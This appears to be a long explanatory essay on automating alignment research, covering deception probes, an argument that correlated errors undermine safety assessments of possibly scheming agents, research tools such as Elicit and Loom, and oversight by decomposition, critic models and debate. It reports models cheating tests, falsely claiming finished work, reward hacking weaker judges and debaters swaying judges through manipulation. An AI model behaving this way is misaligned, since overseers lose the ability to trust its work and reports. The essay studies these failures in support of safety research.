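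| Step | What the team does | Resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Decides to study lies, not flattery or evasion | Neither |
| Define deception | Counts a reply as deceptive if the model states the opposite of what it has worked out | Neither |
| Collect examples | Tells the model to lie on 2,000 factual questions and be truthful on 2,000 others | Arithmetic |
| Build the probe | Writes the code and trains the probe on half the examples | Arithmetic |
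| Improve it | Tries different settings and parts of the network | Chess |
| Score it | Finds that it catches 950 of 1,000 new lies and wrongly flags 10 of 1,000 truthful replies | Arithmetic |
| Look for other explanations | Tests whether the probe is reacting to something other than lying | Chess, up to a point |
| Draw a conclusion | Decides what the score shows about lies that nobody asked for | Neither |
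| Assess the model | Combines the result with other evidence about whether the model is safe to release | Neither |

The probe might be detecting the instruction to lie instead of the lie. The team can test this by telling the model to lie about geography and then asking it about chemistry. If the probe flags the model's truthful answers about chemistry, the probe is probably responding to the instruction. Each alternative explanation suggests a quick test like this, but the team can never be sure it has thought of every explanation.

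Even a probe that passes every test has been tested only on lies the team asked for. Suppose the model later writes a million replies, including 100 lies of its own. If the probe works as well as it did in the test, it catches 95 of them and wrongly flags about 10,000 truthful replies, which are tedious but possible to sort through. But a model that lies for its own reasons may do so by a different internal process, and the probe might catch only 20. The test results would be the same in either case. To tell the two cases apart, the team would need lies that the model told unprompted, and it was building the probe because it had no way to find them. It could train another model to deceive and test the probe on that, but it would then have to decide whether that model was a good stand-in.

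Current AI systems can do much of the work in the middle of the table, and they can also suggest questions, definitions and conclusions. But the team still has little besides its own opinion to judge those suggestions by.

### The argument against relying on automated research

Four researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute have argued that the last two steps could make automated alignment research dangerously misleading. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to align the next, with people handing over more of the work each time. They assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, meaning that they are not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Nobody is sabotaging the research, and it may go wrong anyway. The argument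 runs as follows:

1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. The estimate must show a low risk. It must also be calibrated, so that among systems given a 1 per cent risk of scheming, about 1 in 100 actually are.
2. Making this estimate involves fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. The assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody notices, whether people or agents do the work.
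3. When agents do the work, the errors will probably be harder to catch.
4. Trial and error can't safely correct them, because a misaligned system may be in use before anyone finds the mistake.
5. The agents must therefore do these tasks reliably the first time. Training them on human approval won't achieve this, since people approve of some wrong answers.

Two of the hard tasks correspond to the end of the probe project. One is judging what results from a proxy imply about the system researchers care about. Researchers can't safely put a very capable system in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests, probes and models deliberately trained to misbehave.

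The other difficulty is combining pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose there is an even chance that an agent is scheming, and ten studies each produce a reassuring result that is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 1,024 to 1 (2<sup>10</sup> to 1), and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent.

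Now suppose that all ten studies rest on one assumption about how such agents work. There is a 10 per cent chance that the assumption is wrong, in which case a scheming agent looks exactly as safe as any other. The ten results are then only

1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 1,024 + 0.1) ≈ 9.9

times as likely if the agent is not scheming, and the probability that it is scheming is about 9 per cent. That is some ninety times the first estimate, although no individual study contains a mistake. A hundred more studies of the same kind would leave it at 9 per cent. Only a test of the assumption could lower it much further.

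Investors made a similar error before 2008, when they priced bundles of mortgages using correlations from a period in which house prices had only risen. Bowkis and colleagues warn that correlations between studies can be hard to spot, and that some appear only when three or more studies are considered together. An agent could pick out a few key papers to make the evidence easier to combine, but the result would then depend on which papers it picked.

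They give five reasons to expect errors in AI research to be harder to catch than errors in human research:

- *Optimisation pressure.* Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the errors that survive tend to be the ones reviewers miss.
- *Alien mistakes.* An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which tells the model under test what the test is for. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not look for it.
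- *Correlated work.* Copies of an agent share their training, and so tend to go wrong together.
- *Volume.* Agents can produce more research than people can read carefully, with more hidden links between the results.
- *Arguments that people can't follow.* A method for aligning a system far beyond human ability may depend on concepts that no person understands.

### How well the premises hold up

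One objection to demanding a probability estimate is that AI might do something more ambitious than test the next model. Some people hope it will develop a whole theory of how AI minds work, from which safe designs would follow. Proving the theory's theorems would be a crisp task, but someone would still have to take Wentworth's slow step of deciding whether its definition of deception matches what real systems do.

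Bowkis and colleagues cite physicists' long belief in the aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, as evidence that human judgement is flawed. The example shows that a whole field can be wrong and that experiments can correct it, but it isn't evidence of how often alignment researchers are wrong now. Engineers who test physical systems can also define part of the problem precisely, by listing the situations that matter and measuring how many their tests have covered. This would find many ordinary failures, but it can't show that a test measures the right thing, or help with a system that behaves differently when tested.

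Optimisation pressure is a weaker reason than it first appears, because it can raise the share of errors that reviewers miss without raising the number. Suppose an agent's work contains 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. Training on their approval removes 70 of those 80 and none of the other 20. Reviewers now miss 20 of the remaining 30 errors instead of 20 of 100, but the work has improved. The training makes matters worse if it also teaches the agent to present weak results persuasively, or if reviewers become less careful because they find so few errors.

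There is some evidence that models have bad habits that training could reinforce. On impossible coding tasks, according to figures collected by Bowkis and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. But the evaluators caught these cases, so the figures don't measure how many errors get past reviewers. Volume seems the best supported of the five reasons, because human review fell so far at the company that tried to double its code output.

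A good reply to this argument is that people will know AI research is unreliable and give it less weight. A million AI-written papers might then move them only as much as a few thousand human ones would. People would waste a lot of effort, but they would not become falsely confident. Many careful researchers would probably behave this way. But discounting doesn't solve the problem of shared assumptions. Someone who discounts every study but still adds them up as if they were independent will become confident once there are enough of them. A company keen to release a product may also choose whatever discount supports the release.

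Developers can and do learn by trial and error from alignment failures that appear early. Misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, because the models tend to state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. Griffin (2026) suggests in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* that alignment may lack tasks where one can safely try something, see what happens and adjust, as one can with many other tasks. That is too pessimistic about early failures, but the worry does apply to a system that behaves well until it can do serious harm, since developers would see no early failures to learn from. A method that works on models that are easy to catch may not work on such a system.

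Carlsmith is more hopeful about automation, although he agrees that conceptual work is the hardest to judge. He would automate empirical alignment research first, then use it to run many experiments on ways to evaluate the rest of the research. He is cautiously optimistic that this can produce trustworthy AI researchers as good as the best human ones without any major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. He also expects companies to work hard on judging fuzzy results, because they will want AI to design products and plan biology research, though the solutions might come too late for alignment. He thinks relying on human researchers is also dangerous, because a small number of them working slowly may not keep up if AI takes over the work of making AI more capable.

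Even under Carlsmith's plan, someone has to combine the experimental evidence and decide whether the first automated researchers are safe to use. He accepts that this is partly a conceptual task. He therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about how much of this judgement people can provide themselves and how much experiments can improve it.

Bowkis and colleagues argue from examples and have not measured how many errors reviewers would miss, but they suggest ways to do so. One group could have an agent hide errors in research papers, and another group could try to find them with AI assistance. Researchers could also give novices questions that only experts can judge, and test which tools bring the novices' verdicts closer to the experts'.

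## Tools for finding, recording and generating ideas

Alignment researchers spend much of their time reading, keeping the parts of a problem in mind and looking for something new to try. People have built or proposed tools for all three, but no published trial appears to show that any of them makes alignment researchers more productive. Literature tools have done fairly well in tests on medical and biological studies. Displays that take over part of a researcher's working memory are mostly proposals, and the evidence for steering a language model through many alternative texts is its users' testimony. The best experiments tested research ideas generated by AI, which lost their apparent advantage once people carried them out.

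### Searching and summarising the literature

Elicit is a company whose software, also called Elicit, finds research papers and extracts information from them. Its main product is for systematic reviews, in which researchers try to collect every study on a question and record why they left any out. The user supplies a question and the criteria for including a study, and the software does the following:

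1. It searches for up to 40,000 papers, both by keyword and by meaning. A search by meaning can find a paper that uses none of the user's words, but it is harder to reproduce.
2. It screens the abstracts and then the full texts against the criteria, giving a reason and a supporting quotation for each decision.
3. It fills in a table with the facts the user wants, such as the number of participants, and links each entry to the passage it came from.
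4. It writes a report on up to 200 of the papers, with citations.

Each stage misses some relevant papers. By the company's own 2026 figures, one search by meaning finds 95 per cent of the studies that end up in a finished review. Abstract screening then keeps 97 per cent of the relevant papers and rejects 93 per cent of the irrelevant ones. Full-text screening keeps 99.5 per cent of the remaining relevant papers and rejects 70 per cent of the remaining irrelevant ones. Suppose there are 100 relevant papers, and the search returns 95 of them in a list of 10,000. If those rates hold, the final set contains about 92 relevant papers (95 × 0.97 × 0.995) and 208 irrelevant ones (9,905 × 0.07 × 0.30).

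Losing eight papers in 100 may be acceptable, since people miss papers too. According to the company, two human reviewers working together keep 98 per cent of relevant abstracts but reject only 69 per cent of irrelevant ones. In this example, that would leave them more than 3,000 irrelevant papers to read in full, compared with about 700 if the software screened the abstracts. However, the 95 per cent figure counts only studies that made it into a review, so it leaves out any relevant paper that both the reviewers and the software missed.

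Other researchers' tests of extraction have produced worse results than the company's figure of 96 per cent for methods, participants and interventions. *Evaluating the AI Tool Elicit as a Semi Automated Second Reviewer* (2025) compared the software with human reviewers on 602 facts from 43 studies of psychological factors in skin conditions. The software got 81.4 per cent right and the reviewers 86.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025) tested it on 20 randomised trials. It did well on study design but poorly on the effects of the treatment, where 95 per cent of its answers agreed only partly with the human reviewers'. Effects may be harder to extract because they can be spread over several tables and need interpreting, while a study's design is usually stated in one place.

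The software's answers can also change from one run to the next. When biologists repeated an extraction from different user accounts, 90 per cent of the values matched, but only 46 per cent of the supporting quotations and 30 per cent of the stated reasons matched. In the software's "high-accuracy" mode, 77 per cent of the values matched and none of the reasons did. So although a linked quotation lets a user check an answer, it may not show how the software reached it.

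Medical trials are unusually easy to tabulate because they report many of the same things in much the same way. An alignment researcher might want to know what "deception" means in 200 papers, many of which may never define it. Interpreting those papers is closer to the task that Bianchi and colleagues found the software was weak at. Search by meaning might still help researchers find existing mathematics in other fields, which the developers of infra-Bayesianism reinvented. The software would have to recognise the same structure under different names, which is harder than matching a topic.

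In 2025, Elicit claimed that its software cut the time needed to find papers, screen them and extract data by 80 per cent. If those jobs take up a fifth of a researcher's time, that saving would make research as a whole about 19 per cent faster. Wentworth makes a similar point about Google's search engine, which is plainly useful but did not make research a hundred times more productive.

### Putting working memory on the screen

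Wentworth's proposal grew out of about two years of training researchers, during which he noticed that many of their most useful skills consist of keeping track of something in their heads. Someone working through mathematics may picture an example, a writer may follow what a reader would be thinking at each point, and someone with a complicated problem may keep in mind which constraints matter most. These habits are hard to copy because other people can't see them, but an expert can often describe them when asked. Wentworth would like tools to display what experts track on a screen. This would free the researcher's memory for other work, much as Arabic numerals do by showing the powers of ten, and it would let colleagues see what the researcher has in mind.

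For example, a researcher drafting a definition of deception could have a panel beside the text with three test cases, one of which is an honest mistake. Whenever the researcher changes the definition, the panel would show which cases the new version counts as deceptive. A good definition would exclude the honest mistake and include the other two.

| Draft definition of a deceptive reply | Honest mistake | Consistent lie | True but misleading reply |
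|---|---|---|---|
| It is false | counted | counted | not counted |
| It contradicts what the model says elsewhere | not counted | not counted | not counted |
| It contradicts what the model has worked out internally | not counted | counted | not counted |

Without the panel, the researcher has to remember to try every case on every draft. But the panel only helps with cases that someone has thought of. If the researcher had left out the misleading reply, the third definition would have looked perfect. A language model could suggest cases and fill in the verdicts, but mistakes in its verdicts might be hard to notice, because the researcher would no longer work them out.

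Parts of this exist. ScholarPhi, a research project, shows readers of a scientific paper what a symbol or term means where it appears, and Penrose draws diagrams from typed mathematical notation. Neither tracks a reader's state of mind or the constraints on a problem. Wentworth offered his ideas as guesses that were probably wrong in many ways, and no one seems to have tested whether such displays lead to better research. A fairly simple trial could have researchers look for planted flaws in draft definitions, half of them with the panel and half without.

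### Steering a language model through its alternatives

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. At that stage it is called a base model, and it continues a document in any likely way, whether or not the result is useful. Companies then usually train it further to follow instructions and act as an assistant. In *Cyborgism* (2023), Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus proposed that alignment researchers work with base models and supply the goals and judgement themselves. They called the combination of person and model a "cyborg".

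Their main example of a suitable tool is Loom, an interface that janus built for GPT-3. It works roughly like this:

1. The user writes an opening, such as a conversation between two researchers about detecting lies.
2. The model writes several continuations, which Loom displays as branches of a tree.
3. The user picks one, perhaps changes a few words, and asks for more continuations from there.
4. If a branch goes wrong, the user returns to an earlier point and takes another.

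janus usually chooses again within a paragraph, often from fewer than five continuations but sometimes from as many as 100. The largest of the resulting trees runs to about 10,000 pages.

Choosing between continuations gives the user a lot of influence. Someone who picks from five continuations at each of 20 paragraphs reads only 100 paragraphs, but follows one of about 95 trillion possible routes (5<sup>20</sup>). However, the user can only choose from what the model writes. If one continuation in 50 contains a useful thought, a batch of five has about a 10 per cent chance of including one. A batch of 100 has an 87 per cent chance, but the user has to read them all and recognise the useful thought.

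### Why not use an agent?

Base models at the time tended to drift off topic, invent facts and give a different answer on every attempt. Building an autonomous research assistant required fixing these faults, and Kees and janus feared that the fixes would also help produce agents capable of taking control away from people. They expected such assistants to transform research only shortly before agents became dangerous, leaving little time to benefit from the assistants.

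The same faults can be useful when a person is steering the model. Someone looking for ideas cares about the best answer in a hundred, so variety helps them, whereas a company selling a chatbot has to prevent its worst answers. A model with no memory of the last three weeks can also take a fresh look at a problem, which is difficult for a researcher who has spent those weeks stuck on it.

Kees and janus also worried that an agent with its own goals could shape the research by influencing a user's line of thought at many small points without the user noticing. They argued that a base model only predicts text and does not push it towards any goal, so only the human directs the research.

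Companies have since built capable agents anyway, so the argument against hastening them is much weaker. The worry about hidden goals matters more now because researchers give agents much more of their work.

Kees and janus admitted that much of the evidence for their plan was anecdotal, and worried most that the same tools would help people who make AI more capable. They also thought that useful tools tend to turn into agents. Improving a missile's shape can make it more accurate, but wind and vibration limit the gain until an engineer installs a computer that steers it in flight. Similarly, a Loom user who has made thousands of choices has produced the data for training a model to make those choices.

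The most detailed account comes from janus, who had used GPT-3 intensively for about six months. It had helped with exploring concepts, drafting posts and simulating other researchers' criticisms. But janus wrote that it "has not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, partly because the model was too weak. The larger benefit was a better understanding of language models. janus reports writing in 2020 about why it helps to have a model reason step by step, two years before this became widely known. This understanding is useful to someone who studies these systems, but it came from studying the model closely rather than from the model's ideas about alignment.

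### Who is steering?

One admirer of the proposal replied that the claim that the human does the steering is false unless qualified. The model also affects the direction because it determines the user's options, and characters in its text sometimes seem to pursue goals. Another reader thought the most basic objection was that nobody knows how to tell whether a person still controls the combination of human and model.

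janus's own account gives some support to these objections. In one session, a story produced an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", which described the kind of interface that janus had been trying to imagine. janus had steered towards some sort of revelation, but had not expected a manual and felt that far more had come out than had gone in. Another user described losing any sense of a barrier between their own thoughts and the generated text, and warned others to get enough sleep. janus recognised the experience, but found that seeing several continuations side by side made each one feel more arbitrary and less powerful.

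To help settle this, two people with opposite views on a question could use Loom separately, starting from the same opening. If each ended up with a text supporting their own view, the people would be steering the text, though they might not be learning much. If both reached the same conclusion, the model would probably be steering it.

### More ideas, or better ones?

Even a well-steered model may be solving the wrong problem. Wentworth thinks alignment research already has plenty of random ideas. One reader objected that a field with no agreed framework needs stranger ideas than it has, and should look for new starting points. Wentworth replied that he would rather have a new researcher with an original programme than another person working on an existing one, but only if the new researcher understood the constraints on a solution.

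Suppose a solution has to meet ten constraints, each of which independently rules out half of all ideas. Only one idea in 1,024 meets them all, so a researcher who takes five minutes to assess each idea would need about 85 hours, on average, to find one. With 20 constraints it would take about 87,000 hours, which is longer than a career. A language model should do better than chance because its training data describes many of the constraints, but people may not have written down the most important ones in alignment.

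janus mentions a running joke in which a collaborator suggests an idea and janus replies that GPT had already suggested it days or months before. If that is accurate, the model was producing good ideas and janus was failing to act on them until a person proposed them too. It is also easy to find a forerunner of almost any idea in 10,000 pages of text, particularly in hindsight. On either reading, janus did not lack ideas so much as a way to tell which of them mattered.

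A tool can also make that judgement harder. In a discussion of janus's plans, one critic imagined a tool that made work ten times faster in directions that look promising but lead nowhere, and only twice as fast in directions that lead to a solution. Researchers pursuing the useless directions would look the most productive, and their progress would seem to show that they had chosen well. janus agreed that this was a serious concern, but answered that any research method can have the same effect, including asking colleagues for frequent feedback.

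### What happened when people carried out AI's ideas

The best test so far of whether AI's ideas are good comes from research on language models. In an earlier blind comparison, experts rated an AI agent's research ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had 43 researchers carry out some of the ideas, 24 from the AI and 19 from people. The researchers chose their preferred topics but received ideas at random, without being told the source. They could change experimental details but not the central method. They had three months, spent an average of 103 hours and wrote a short paper on the results. Another 58 experts then reviewed the projects, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

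All scores are averages out of 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI's ideas at first scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures, but their scores then fell significantly more on all four. They finished slightly behind, but the study included so few projects that this difference could be due to chance. The study shows that the AI's early lead was misleading, but not that the human ideas were better.

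Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the drop. Reviewers gave both groups almost the same marks for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea, although the people with AI ideas spent about 19 fewer hours on them. A more likely reason is that reviewers have to guess whether a proposal will work but can see the results of a finished project.

The way the agent chose its ideas may also have contributed. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the agent generated 4,000 rough ideas for each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a Swiss tournament, a format in which ideas with similar records compete against each other. Picking the most impressive of thousands of proposals favours ideas whose flaws aren't visible in the proposal, as well as good ideas.

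The agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model now long out of date, and only six of the 43 projects were about safety. Newer models probably have better ideas. But the study also tested the human reviewers, whose first impressions predicted the results poorly. Among the AI's ideas, those that seemed more exciting as proposals tended to be less exciting as finished projects. In conceptual alignment research, nobody can run an experiment to correct the first impression before having to rely on the idea, so researchers may have only the early ratings, on which AI looked best.

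### A narrower range

A model's ideas may be good individually and still resemble each other. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) extracted the central ideas from real papers, then gave language models the earlier work those papers built on and asked them for their own ideas. The models' ideas covered a much narrower range of contribution types than the papers' ideas did. The models repeatedly combined a prominent technical concept with something related. People were more likely to replace a component that kept failing, separate two mechanisms that others had confused, or give a precise form to one part of a problem.

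The last two are close to the operationalisation work that Wentworth finds slow, so the models seem weakest where he most wants help. But the comparison favours people in one respect, because the human ideas came from many different teams and included only those that became papers. Kees and janus would probably blame the training that turns a base model into an assistant, since they think it reduces variety. Giving base models the same task would test that explanation.

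None of this measures how the models affect the people who use them. A researcher might take a conventional suggestion and do something original with it, or reject it and look elsewhere. The greater risk is to the field. If a hundred researchers ask the same model what to try next, each may get an idea that is new to them, but their projects together may explore a narrower range of ideas than they would have without the model.

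## Tools for checking arguments: decomposition, criticism and debate

Researchers who use tools to produce more arguments also have more arguments to check. Suppose a researcher writes 20 arguments a year, two of them wrong, and catches one of the two. If a tool raises the output to 100 arguments at the same error rate, ten are wrong, and a researcher who still catches half of them misses five instead of one. For many purposes, five missed mistakes in 100 arguments is no worse than one in 20. But if a single mistake could lead a company to release a dangerous system, the researcher would have to catch nine of the ten to be as safe as before.

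Arguments about alignment are harder to check than arithmetic, so researchers have looked for ways to help people judge work they could not have produced themselves. Researchers call this scalable oversight. The main methods are splitting an argument into small parts, having a model criticise it, and having two models debate it.

To compare the methods, suppose the engineers from the honesty problem reason like this about the system that writes their code:

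1. The model gave 3 false answers to 1,000 questions whose answers we know.
2. A deceptive model would have given more false answers than that.
3. So the model is not deceptive.
4. So when it says that its code has no back door, the code has none.

This argument has four flaws. The engineers have misread their records, which show 30 false answers. Step 2 is doubtful, because a deceptive model might tell the truth whenever people can check. Step 4 does not follow from step 3, because an honest model can overlook a back door. And the test counted only false answers, so it would miss a model that deceives people with true but misleading ones.

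### Splitting an argument into parts

Factored cognition is the idea that a group can do a complex intellectual task even if each member sees only a small part of it. The research organisation Ought (2018) built a web app called Mosaic to test this with people. A participant who receives a question can answer it directly, or break it into smaller questions for others and combine their answers. If AI systems could work this way, a person could check any part of the work without understanding the whole.

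Relay, another of the organisation's apps, dropped the question-and-answer structure to see how people would choose to divide the work. *Solving Math Problems by Relay* mentions a problem about prime numbers that needed a fast way to test whether a number is prime. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

Other tasks are much harder to divide. The organisation hoped to split tasks as difficult as the hardest textbook exercises, but one commentator doubted that a small group could solve those without further tricks, such as automating the splitting or reusing strategies that had worked before. Much of the difficulty of such an exercise is finding the right approach, and until someone finds it, it isn't obvious which parts to hand out. Wentworth's search for a good definition of deception has the same problem.

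In 2019, the organisation switched from splitting up tasks to splitting up the evaluation of experts' work. More than 60 participants put in over 150 hours a week between them. In one experiment, staff wrote short arguments for claims about film reviews. Each participant saw a single step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. This was enough to distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, because participants noticed implausible steps in the arguments for false claims.

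Longer arguments are harder to check this way. Suppose each checker rejects 70 per cent of bad steps but also 10 per cent of good ones, and an argument is rejected if any of its steps is. A sound argument of five steps passes 59 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>5</sup>), and one with a single bad step passes 20 per cent of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup> × 0.3). With 20 steps, the figures fall to 12 and 4 per cent. A sound argument is still three times as likely to pass as a flawed one, but the checkers now reject most sound arguments.

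If the engineers split their argument among several checkers, whoever compares step 1 with the records will find the 30 false answers. Only a checker who sees steps 3 and 4 together can notice that honest models make mistakes. The checker who gets step 2 has to judge how a deceptive model would behave, and might not think of one that lies selectively.

Splitting an argument into steps is least likely to reveal the problem with misleading answers. In step 1, "deceptive" effectively means giving false answers, while in step 3 it means trying to mislead people. Each step can look reasonable to someone who doesn't know what the word means in the other.

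Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about step 2. Splitting a hard judgement often leaves smaller judgements on which experts still disagree, such as how much we can learn about one model from an experiment on another. They think splitting is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research. Someone also has to combine the judgements on the parts, which is difficult when the pieces of evidence share assumptions.

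### Asking a model for objections

A critic model sees the whole argument and points out flaws, and a person or another model decides whether the objections are right. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) summarise the early studies in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In 2022, Saunders and colleagues found that a model's criticisms helped people spot flaws in summaries, and that larger models were better critics but wrote text that was harder to criticise. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues found that a critic called CriticGPT helped people find mistakes in code written by a model, though critics also invented problems.

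A critic can raise more false objections than correct ones. Suppose 10 of an argument's 100 steps are wrong, and a critic objects to 80 per cent of the wrong steps and 20 per cent of the sound ones. It makes 8 correct objections and 18 false ones. A researcher who accepts them all will spoil more than twice as many steps as they fix, so the critic is useful only to someone who can tell which objections are correct.

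Elasky and colleagues tested when a critic helps a weaker judge. One copy of a strong model answered a programming problem or an abstract visual puzzle and defended its answer. Another copy said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only from the model that gave the answer. They scored the judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

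| Strong model | Judge | Task | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. In those pairs, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked the answers much less when they had a critic, and simply relayed the critic's opinion. In the other three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling which answers were right, and the judge tested what the critic said.

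Where the critic helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers, without rejecting many more of the right ones. Invented objections therefore seem to have done little damage here, perhaps because a judge can check an objection to a program by working through the input that is supposed to break it. A single criticism gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument between the two copies made no measurable difference. Five pairs of models are too few to establish a general rule, and Elasky and colleagues say that tasks without clear answers remain to be tested.

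*The Counterexample Game* (2026) comes closer to the work that Wentworth finds slow. One copy of a language model looks for a counterexample to a definition of an everyday concept, such as "friend". Another copy repairs the definition, and the process repeats. People sometimes disagreed about which counterexamples were valid, but they agreed often enough to show that some were better than others. A researcher could use a model this way to test draft definitions of deception, but would often have to decide alone whether a disputable counterexample was valid.

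A critic that read the engineers' whole argument would probably raise the familiar worry that a deceptive model might lie selectively, and object that an honest model can miss a back door. It might also notice that the meaning of "deceptive" shifts. It would need the records to find the mistake in step 1.

It might also generate a plausible but irrelevant objection, that 1,000 questions are too few. If only 3 answers in 1,000 were false, the model's error rate on such questions would almost certainly be below 1 per cent. A million more questions of this kind would not establish its error rate on questions the engineers can't check. If they accepted this objection, they could spend months improving the wrong part of the argument.

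### Letting two models argue

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to oversee AI. Two equally capable models defend opposite answers, and a less capable judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the assumption that lies are harder to defend than to refute. If one model makes a false claim, its opponent can point to the weakest part of it, and the judge only has to settle that point. Training that rewards the winner should then favour honest arguments.

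Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with people on ten scientific and technological topics that few of them were likely to know. It went as follows:

1. The judge chose one of two statements and gave a confidence rating.
2. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each received one of the statements to defend.
3. In each of three rounds, both models wrote up to 100 words without seeing what the other was writing in that round.
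4. The judge read the debate and chose again.

About half the judges started with a false belief about the topic in general. Each judge chose between two statements, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, individual judges | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, individual judges | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, majority vote of a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
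| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

All three gains from debate were statistically significant. But individual judges' accuracy was still not far above chance, so debate mostly helped them recover from their false beliefs. Voting as a group was more accurate, while discussing the question after the debate did not help. Judges who were at least 85 per cent confident after a debate were right 75 per cent of the time, but fewer than 30 per cent were that confident.

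*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar result for claims about COVID-19. Debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, while consultancy lowered it slightly.

Many research assistants work like consultants: they reach a conclusion and then explain why it is right. This can be dangerous even when the assistant improves. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants. Consultants in such tests have to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so the judges became less accurate. An assistant that chose its own answers would be right more often, but its user would have the same trouble noticing when it was wrong.

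### When debate doesn't help

Debate has worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage over consultancy shrinks when the judge has the text too, so some of the benefit comes from finding the relevant passage rather than from better judgement. This is still useful to an engineer who has a million lines of code to check, because a debater can point to the suspicious ones. But quoting a passage can't settle whether a deceptive model would have failed the engineers' test.

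When Carro and colleagues used AI judges, debate had inconsistent effects on accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent with debate. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which could be due to chance, and accuracy fell from 72 to 48 per cent for Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model.

Panels of AI judges also tended to follow the majority. In groups of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5 per cent of the time after discussion and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In groups of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. An alignment team that uses several AI reviewers would therefore do better to choose different models than to add copies of one.

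Debaters can also win by exploiting how people judge arguments. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, one side used jargon, logical fallacies, extra length or an argument built around an early impression. These tricks shifted verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not it was right. The researchers kept only manipulations that had swayed at least one AI judge, so the figure measures the effect of deliberate manipulation rather than ordinary debate.

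Training makes such tricks a bigger concern because it rewards whatever convinces the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker judge model as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and its reward kept rising while its answers got worse.

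In the other version, the model also played a critic, which was rewarded more when the judge rejected the answer. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent with the critic and 72.6 per cent without it. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3 per cent, so the critic closed a little under half the gap. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the model learned to exploit it sooner, but letting the model reply to its critic made up for this. Extra rounds may therefore matter more in training than they did in the tests by Elasky and colleagues.

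But the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms, and eventually won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to limit it to 150 words, which stopped this but also kept it from explaining complicated objections. They noticed the exploitation because the problems were in mathematics, and they could compare the verdicts with the correct answers. In a debate about alignment, researchers might mistake a critic that won this way for a very good one.

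### Long arguments with a hidden mistake

An honest debater can lose to an argument that is too long to check. Suppose a model presents 1,000 plausible steps, one of which is wrong. Its opponent may correctly reject the conclusion but be unable to find the wrong step. If the opponent picks a step at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, and otherwise the judge will see it criticize a sound step.

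In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover–estimator debate to reduce this problem. Roughly, a model called the prover breaks its claim into smaller ones, and the estimator assigns each one a probability of being true. The prover can then dispute an estimate, and the two debate that claim in the same way. The estimator doesn't have to find the exact mistake, as long as its estimates are hard to fault. So far the case for this protocol is mainly mathematical.

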